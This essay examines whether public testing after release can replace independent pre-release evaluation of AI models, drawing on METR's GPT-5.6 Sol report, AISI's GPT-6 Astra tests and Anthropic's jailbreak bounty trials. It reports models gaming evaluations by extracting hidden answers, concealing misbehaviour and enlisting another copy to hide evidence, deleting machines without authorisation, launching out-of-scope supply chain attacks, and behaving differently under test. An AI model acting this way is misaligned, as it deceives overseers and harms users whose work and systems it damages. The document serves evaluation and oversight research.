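# Can outside testing after release replace independent testing of AI models before release?

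## The two stages of testing and the claim that one can replace the other

Independent testing of an AI model is testing by people outside the company that built it. These testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and for faults in behaviour, such as a readiness to help with a crime when a user phrases the request in the right way. Before the company releases a model to customers or the public, outsiders need its permission to test the model, which is called pre-release access. After release, anyone who can use or download the model can test it without an invitation, which is called post-release testing.

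Developers give a small number of organisations access to models before release, often for a week or less and on terms the developers set. Released models have a vast number of users, and some of them are experts with time to test the models. If these users find the faults anyway, a developer might reasonably ask what independent testing before release adds.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI published in February 2026, divides a model's life into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and rewards, which includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. In system integration, they connect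 the model to other software, such as tools for web access and filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs. The last two stages are deployment, then monitoring and updates. Refusal training, filters and monitoring together make up a model's safeguards.

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before public release and sometimes without one. The report singles out these systems as ones that outsiders neither use nor understand. Some developers now add a limited release between internal use and general release. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra first to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities in their own systems. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the move to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.

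Before the limited release, only the developer's staff and the people they invite can test the model. Selected customers get access next, and the public last. The public may receive either a closed model or an open-weight one. A closed model runs only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, which are the numbers that training produced.

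Developers keep adjusting models and the software around them after release. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of an assessment can mislead within days or weeks.

### Who tests, and what they can see

Testers differ in how closely they are tied to the developer. In-house staff have the closest ties. An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside the company for a period, with access to some internal models, data and staff. A contracted evaluator tests under an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid, usually from its own offices. An unaffiliated tester is a researcher, company or ordinary user with no such agreement.

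Anthropic announced the first embedded assessment arrangement in mid-September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI followed in November with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms fell short of that. Apollo's staff may work inside OpenAI for four months, but according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it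 won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Four kinds of material matter most below. A version without safeguards is a copy of the model with refusals or filters removed, which testers use to measure what the model can do without them. Reasoning text is the working a model writes out before it answers, and it can help a tester tell a refusal from a real inability. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved at various points in training. The ordinary product is what customers get. The table draws mainly on the classification of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

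| Tester | Version without safeguards | Reasoning text | Training checkpoints | Ordinary product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded assessor | Some internal models, by agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Yes |
| Contracted evaluator | Sometimes | Sometimes | If the developer offers them | Yes, often in an early copy |
| Unaffiliated tester, closed model | No | Usually not in full | No | Yes |
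| Unaffiliated tester, open-weight model | Can make one by further training | Yes | Only if published | Yes |

The last row is an exception because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its internal workings and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues class this as the deepest level of access, and contracted evaluators of closed models seldom get it. For open-weight models, outsiders can see more after release than most evaluators see before it, and so can anyone who wants to misuse them.

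### The case for testing after release

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest published case for unaffiliated testers in *FLARE-AI*. They built a shared system for flaw reports, which are structured accounts of a model's faults that outsiders send to developers or registers. The paper argues that developers cannot find every critical flaw in general-purpose AI, which billions of people use, especially when people use it in settings the developers never considered. Outside researchers and users bring a wider range of subject knowledge, new ways of looking for flaws, independence, and greater speed and volume. Volume matters most for rare flaws, since a few evaluators may never try the input that triggers one.

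The point about independence has grown stronger as contracted testing has become more common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra but got four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to the companies having "all the bargaining power". METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers, and Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic. Someone who tests a released product doesn't need any such arrangement with its developer.

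Unaffiliated testers can also be professionals. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information usable in planning an attack, in under 12 hours of testing each. The companies had no say in the choice of tester, topic or date. However, the GAO accepted Anthropic's point that the exercise involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between products.

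Another argument for testing after release is that it is more realistic. Tests before release are artificial, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make their results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly behave differently when the situation looks like a test, which should be less of a problem in ordinary use. Testers after release examine the version the public uses, whereas Charnock and colleagues concede that a model may change so much in the weeks before launch that evaluators will have tested a different version.

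Developers have their own version of the argument, called iterative deployment, in which they release models in steps, watch what happens, and use the lessons on the next model. About two years after it opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI reported that it had learned "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about safety and misuse from deployment, partly because misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* likewise claims that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The newest statement, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), holds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. As evidence, it describes how OpenAI observed failures that its tests missed, paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored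 limited access. All of this happened during monitored internal use, so it is good evidence for watching a model at work before trusting it widely, but gives much less support to the idea that the public has to be the one using it.

In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that open systems have a long record of improving security because more people can experiment with them and spot weaknesses. It also predicted that some form of third-party testing would become a legal requirement for deploying models widely.

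It is hard to find anyone who argues that outside testing after release should fully replace independent testing before it. OpenAI's July post calls tests before release "essential", and Longpre and colleagues want better channels for reporting flaws in deployed systems but do not propose dropping earlier tests. These writers support shifting effort to the period after release, or at least adding more effort there. In practice, however, replacement is common. Most third-party assessment today relies on public information and publicly accessible products, which Brundage and colleagues call "valuable but insufficient". According to NPR, no law requires developers to use outside evaluators. If a developer invites no outside evaluators before release, the only outside testing happens afterward.

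There are three objections to relying on outside testing after release. First, people can be harmed between a model's release and the discovery of its flaw, which Charnock and colleagues see as the main drawback of denying outsiders earlier access. Second, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Third, the public never sees the riskiest versions, since companies run models internally that they may never release. The research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning say in Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies often do this without having deployed internal safeguards.

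### Two questions that often get confused

Arguments on both sides tend to confuse when testing happens with who does it. People usually picture a few contractors testing before release and a crowd testing afterwards, but either group can test at either stage. A developer can invite a crowd before launch, as Anthropic has done to look for jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model past its safeguards. An evaluator with an agreement can keep working after launch. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested some systems before deployment and others afterwards in its first year. It did the later testing partly to create a baseline for judging new models.

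The case for post-release testing changes when the timing of tests is separated from who runs them and what access they have. Freedom from conflicts of interest depends on who pays the tester and who grants permission. A publicly funded institute could have much of that freedom before release, especially if the law gave it a right of access, which is roughly what Kokotajlo wants. Breadth of expertise depends on whom the developer invites. Deep access can be given before or after release, and Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to a given version after newer ones replace it, so that others can repeat the tests. The number of testers is harder to separate from timing, because a developer can invite hundreds or thousands of people before release, but at some point the invitation becomes a release.

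Real use is the only advantage of testing after release that strictly depends on timing, and internal use and limited release provide some of it early. Much of the case for testing after release is therefore a case for using different testers, and a developer could give those testers access before release.

### What a substitute would have to do

For post-release testing to replace pre-release access, it would have to find the same flaws, find them in time and get them fixed.

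To replace independent testing before release, outside testing after release would have to find the same flaws. Even if users reported a thousand jailbreaks in a month, their reports would not replace an evaluator's measurement of how much a version without safeguards could help with a cyberattack, because refusals and filters in the ordinary product can hide the limit of what a model can do. Usage limits may also stop outside testers from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. Both obstacles largely disappear with an open-weight model, which makes this condition much easier to meet.

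"In time" means before serious harm occurs and while the developer still has a remedy. The developer has several remedies before release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing and fixing that ends in a decision on whether to release the model at all. After release, testers and people with bad intentions start on the same day with the same product, and luck partly determines who finds a given flaw first.

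A flaw gets fixed only if a report reaches someone able to act and that person acts. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers often do not know where to send a report. Unaffiliated testers are not the only ones who have trouble getting flaws fixed, however. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, found few documented company responses even to the findings of government institutes and specialist evaluators.

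How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the kind of pre-release testing being replaced. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. A large public is likely to find those same vulnerabilities soonest. The hurried testing that developers mostly allow now is therefore the easiest to replace for finding flaws, though it still has the advantage of happening before release. Four weeks with a version without safeguards would be much harder to replace, and few outside evaluators have had that.

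## GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026: what evaluators learned before release

METR, a nonprofit that measures how much work AI systems can do on their own, had better access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than most contracted evaluators get, so its evaluation gives a fair idea of what outsiders can learn before release. METR published its findings on June 26, 2026, while OpenAI was still preparing to deploy the model. OpenAI's system card, the safety report that goes with a launch, is dated July 9.

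### What OpenAI gave METR

METR (2026) reports that OpenAI let it use Sol's final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, which METR calls "railfree". METR could also read Sol's raw reasoning text. OpenAI sent a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also told METR about incidents in which Sol had misbehaved inside the company.

Access to the final checkpoint let METR test the model OpenAI meant to release rather than an earlier version. The incident reports covered Sol's behaviour while OpenAI's staff used it for real work, which METR could not have observed from outside the company.

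### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR's main measure of a model's ability is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a full day. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR can fit a curve to the results and find the horizon. A horizon of 11 hours means the model has an even chance of completing work that would take a person about 11 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the figure does not measure how long the model runs.

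The method failed with Sol because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol built submissions that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

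METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

The estimates differ so much because a strong model's horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks. If the cheating attempts count as failures, the curve falls to 50% at around 11 hours. If they count as successes, the curve hardly drops within the range of the tasks, and METR has to extend it far past the longest one to find where it reaches 50%. If they are excluded, METR has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so a very wide range of curves fits the remaining data.

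Each of the three rules can misstate a model's ability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with engineering work it didn't do. Throwing the attempt out leaves a sample that is too easy if the model cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest.

METR had run into this problem before on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, and human review of the successful runs reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. For Sol, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

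How often a model cheats also depends on the test. METR notes that the prompts and exact wording of a task can change the rate. Sol didn't stand out when the AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, against 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in that comparison cheated at least some of the time.

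### What METR concluded

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It still judged that Sol is not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

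METR, the evaluator with the best access, based that judgement of Sol's capability on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The judgement may well be correct, but METR's own measurement did little to support it.

METR was more positive about OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour. Sol cheated and hid its misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It credited OpenAI's practices of monitoring internal use extensively, sharing incidents, and avoiding training the model on its reasoning text, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions.

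Catching obvious misbehavior is poor evidence that evaluators would catch subtle misbehavior, which weakens this inference. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning text and did not reliably admit it when asked. METR itself warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Some incidents OpenAI disclosed already suggested such behavior, including Sol's attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

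Apollo Research, another evaluator with early access, had a similar difficulty. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Apollo found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Either Sol was worse at recognising tests, or it recognised them and didn't mention them. METR thinks that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

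### What a user could have found after release

Ordinary users who gave Sol long coding tasks and checked the work carefully would have discovered sooner or later that it cheats. A skilled group with a budget could also have estimated its time horizon. METR has done this without the developers' help for the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and marks those evaluations "No company involvement" on its website. Sol's cheating would have confused the estimate after release just as it did before, and outsiders without the raw reasoning text would have found some of the cheating harder to spot.

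Users would have had more trouble working out how often Sol misbehaves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an incident in which an employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. A user who suffered this would know it can happen, but not whether it happens once in 40 tasks or once in 40,000.

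Before launch, OpenAI estimated how often Sol would do something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It used a method it calls deployment simulation, which took earlier sessions in which staff had used AI models for coding, let Sol continue from the same point, and had an automated monitor grade what Sol did. Transformer reports a rate of about 1 in 400 tasks. OpenAI saw increases of similar size over GPT-5.5 when it monitored Sol's actual internal use. The method provides some of the benefit of real use before release, but only the developer has the records to run it.

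Ordinary users could not have measured what Sol can do without its safeguards. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints and a version without safeguards, with OpenAI's biology filters off. It concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but that the model's judgement had important limits. AISI found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that the simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's.

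Anyone repeating these tests on the released product would have run into the filters. OpenAI claims that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Security professionals can apply to OpenAI for a version with fewer restrictions, so a few outsiders could come closer to repeating the tests after release, but they would again need the company's permission.

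### GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off

Three months later, AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra gave an even clearer example of something users could hardly have found. AISI tested the model before its public release, in a simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. In a supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

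When AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

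AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation. But AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks, so the 29.2% indicates how much depends on those safeguards working rather than what customers would see.

OpenAI's own account of Astra was much more favourable. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol had. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work and AISI built a situation in which an attack was a tempting shortcut. But the less flattering result emerged only when an outside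 tester chose its own scenario and had permission to turn off the filters. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for describing these independent findings in the system card but leaving them out of its launch announcement.

AISI said that information from earlier incidents helped it assess the model's behaviour. Failures in use can therefore improve the next round of tests before release. AISI added that evaluators also need to spot failures that no previous model has shown, and called this an urgent open problem.

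### How long evaluators get

Most documented test periods are much shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. The table's figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes a system card or an evaluator's report for each. Because miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, the figures are less certain than those in the original documents.

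| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented test period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers never disclose how long outside testing lasted, so these cases may not be typical. Even the longest testing period left little time to act on the findings. METR first received a GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025 and shared preliminary results on August 1, six days before OpenAI released the model. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long.

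Short tests also tend to understate what a model can do. OpenAI's guidance for evaluators cites an AISI experiment in which raising the model's computing budget tenfold improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. In a harder simulated network that AISI used in late 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An evaluator with three working days could run several such attempts in parallel but would have little time to study the results and try again, while testers after release have no such deadline.

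### Earlier versions and late results

Evaluators often test a version that differs from the one customers get. METR had Sol's final checkpoint, but SecureBio had two earlier ones. More recently, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the harder network. In TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says that this was a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. The finding can still be a valid measure of underlying ability, but it can't show how well the released safeguards work.

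The public also learned of that result late. AISI tested a pre-launch version of the model but published the result about two weeks after release. Testing before release helps the developer, and any government officials the evaluator tells, make decisions in time. It doesn't necessarily help customers or people defending computer networks, who may get the information no sooner than they would from post-release testing.

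Testing without safeguards can also cause harm. In an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. The agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluators who want the deepest access need matching security, which is a reasonable argument for giving versions without safeguards to only a few organisations.

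### Who controls the results

OpenAI describes this kind of work as independent. It argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessors protect it against blind spots and confirming its own beliefs. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results.

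METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and computing credits. Its account of the Sol evaluation is more guarded than OpenAI's. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. The two sides had an informal understanding that this review would cover confidential information and not METR's conclusions about risk, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

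The contract excerpts OpenAI published show how far that control can reach. One requires the tester to get written approval before publishing and treats anything the tester produces with an unreleased model as confidential. A company never releases its version without safeguards, so on a plain reading the results from that version stay under its control even after the ordinary model launches. Another excerpt exempts academic findings made with the publicly available version, so unaffiliated testers have the most freedom to publish results that are less useful for judging a model's full abilities.

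The developer also decides whether an evaluation happens at all. METR marks every evaluation of a closed model on its list as a partnership with the company. In late October 2026 the list included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra, and METR gave no reason for the omission. AISI has its own agreements with developers, and embedded assessors may eventually get deeper access, but both still need the developer's consent.

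METR nevertheless called the Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward", and argued that it is useful to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. That defence is fair as long as both sides keep to the informal understanding. The Sol report was mostly reassuring about OpenAI, so it did not test that understanding much. A harsher conclusion based on confidential incidents would test it better.

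## Anthropic's jailbreak trials: invited testers compared with the open public

Only a few specialist teams examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. People who favour post-release testing expect the wider public to find what such small teams miss. Anthropic came closest to testing this when it paid invited testers to attack a set of filters for about two months and then, in February 2025, let anyone on the internet attack a later version.

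Anthropic calls the filters Constitutional Classifiers. Each is an AI model that checks what the user types or what the main model writes and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples. It permits questions about common medicines, for example, but forbids questions about acquiring restricted chemicals.

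Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. They reasoned that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert would need detailed, reliable help with nearly all of them. A jailbreak that gets one answer by luck is much less useful to such a person than one that works every time.

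### The two trials

For the first trial, Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405, including academics, experienced testers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

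The testers had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built. An automated grader compared each answer with answers from a version without safeguards, and passed it if it scored at least half as well for detail. For most of the trial, testers could try once more after learning which answers had passed.

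None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as those from the version without safeguards, no report passed on more than five. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, not in the part Anthropic was testing. The error let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it.

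The public demonstration ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post the company later updated, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline universal one.

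| | Invited testers | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About two months | One week |
| People | 405 invited, 183 active | 13,960 users, of whom 339 passed at least one level |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 by the 339, over 10,000 by all users |
| Target | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 in total | Prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, $55,000 in total |
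| Passed every question | Nobody | Four participants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Anthropic usually describes the invited trial as "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the bottom of the estimated range. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate relies on testers' own reports of their time and may be too high. The headline figure of 339 public participants excludes more than 13,000 people who tried the demonstration without passing a level.

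### Why the comparison is not clean

The invited testers and the public attacked different systems, so the public's success does not show that it was better at finding jailbreaks. The invited testers faced a much stricter prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai and would have been close to unusable as a commercial product. Anthropic then retrained the classifiers so that they increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the same figures for the system in which testers found one universal jailbreak.

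The public also had an easier task in other ways. Participants faced fewer questions, all on one subject, and an automated grader gave them quick feedback on their answers. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could update them and investigate users who kept triggering them.

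The invited testers had larger rewards and more time each. Dividing the estimated hours by the number of people gives about 26 hours per active invited tester and 11 per public participant who passed a level. Total effort was similar, since the public participants' estimated 3,700 hours falls within the estimated range for the invited group. The public demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a crowd succeeds by putting in more hours.

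Later trials suggest that the system mattered more than who attacked it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the bounty exercise on several designs, with eight questions. The first design was a pair of older-style classifiers set to refuse few harmless requests. Bounty testers found four universal jailbreaks in it, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Paid testers could also break the more usable kind of classifier, so the first group's failure probably had a lot to do with the prototype's strictness.

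In the public demonstration, a crowd tested a safeguard before its deployment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already on the market, but Anthropic had not yet put the classifiers into its products and said it wanted to improve them first. A developer can arrange this kind of test when the test questions are safe to hand out.

Counting only universal jailbreaks also makes both results look better for Anthropic. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed by that choice because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Testers in the invited trial found such gaps, getting past the safeguards on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in four.

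### How many attempts it takes to find a rare flaw

The case for a crowd depends on simple probability. Suppose a flaw shows in a fraction p of attempts. Each attempt misses it with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a flaw appears once in 100,000 attempts, testers have about a 3% chance of finding it in 3,000 attempts and about a 95% chance in 300,000. For a flaw that appears with probability p per attempt, the chance of finding it in n attempts is roughly np when n is small compared with 1/p, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles the chance. Returns diminish after that, and testers need about 3/p attempts to reach 95%.

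One in 100,000 is a realistic figure. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for their counts.

| System tested | Queries | High-risk flaws found | One flaw per | Chance in 3,000 attempts | Chance in 300,000 attempts |
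|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 queries | 5% | More than 99% |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 queries | 3% | 93% |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 queries | 3% | 93% |

These rates are rough. With only two finds, the single classifier's rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 31,000 to one in 930,000.

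In the public demonstration, the 339 counted participants made more than 300,000 chats in about 3,700 hours, or roughly 80 an hour. At that pace, five evaluators working a 40-hour week would make about 16,000 attempts and have a 15% chance of finding a one-in-100,000 flaw. Most outside evaluators of unreleased models get about a week. By this estimate, a crowd is much better at finding rare flaws in safeguards.

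By the same formula, if testers find nothing in n attempts, they can say with 95% confidence only that the flaw appears in fewer than about 3 in n attempts. A team that finds nothing in 3,000 attempts can rule out, at that confidence, flaws more common than about one in 1,000, but a product with millions of daily queries could still run into rarer ones every day.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula's biggest mistake is to treat every attempt as equally likely to succeed. Only 2.4% of the people who tried Anthropic's demonstration passed at least one level. If one tester in a hundred has a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt and the others have no chance, the average is still one in 100,000. An ordinary crowd then needs 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer that recruits only the skilled 1% needs only 3,000 attempts for the same chance.

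Bounty testers sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage system in the table and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Such tools also reduce the crowd's advantage in numbers, because a small team can use them to generate attempts far faster than people can type.

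Jailbreak attempts are not independent. A tester who rewords one idea fifty times has made much closer to one attempt than fifty, and thousands of people copying the same trick from a forum add little, so a crowd makes fewer independent attempts than its message count suggests. People also learn as they go, so later attempts can be better than earlier ones. All four successes in Anthropic's seven-day demonstration came in the last two days, which would have had less than a 1% chance of happening if each success had been equally likely to fall on any day. But participants also needed time to work through the levels, and Anthropic announced the prizes only on February 5, which may have attracted more effort.

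The formula gives the chance that somebody finds a flaw, which is higher than the chance that the developer hears about it. This was a small problem in Anthropic's demonstration, because its own grader recorded the submissions and the company paid the winners. After an ordinary release, a finder may keep quiet, sell the jailbreak or use it. If one attempt in 100,000 finds a flaw and only one finder in ten reports it, 300,000 attempts give a 95% chance that someone finds the flaw but a 26% chance that the developer receives a report.

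The public can't find some flaws, however many attempts it makes. For example, AISI ran its supply chain tests of GPT-6 Astra with the filters off, which the public can't do.

Finally, p depends on what counts as a flaw and what the organiser pays for, because testers will look for whatever wins the prize. Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring invited testers mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. They judged some of the high-scoring answers to be much less useful than the scores implied.

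Anthropic's final design in the 2026 paper combines classifiers with a check on the main model's internal activity that takes little compute. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. The system also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This is a better result than the prototype's, because a company could sell a system that refuses so little. But 1,700 hours is less than half the effort of the 2025 demonstration, and experts broke the earlier two-stage version, so a universal jailbreak may still exist.

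### Gray Swan's contests

Public contests of this kind go back at least to 2023, when participants at the DEF CON hacker conference attacked eight language models. The organisers called it the first public red teaming event for closed models, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

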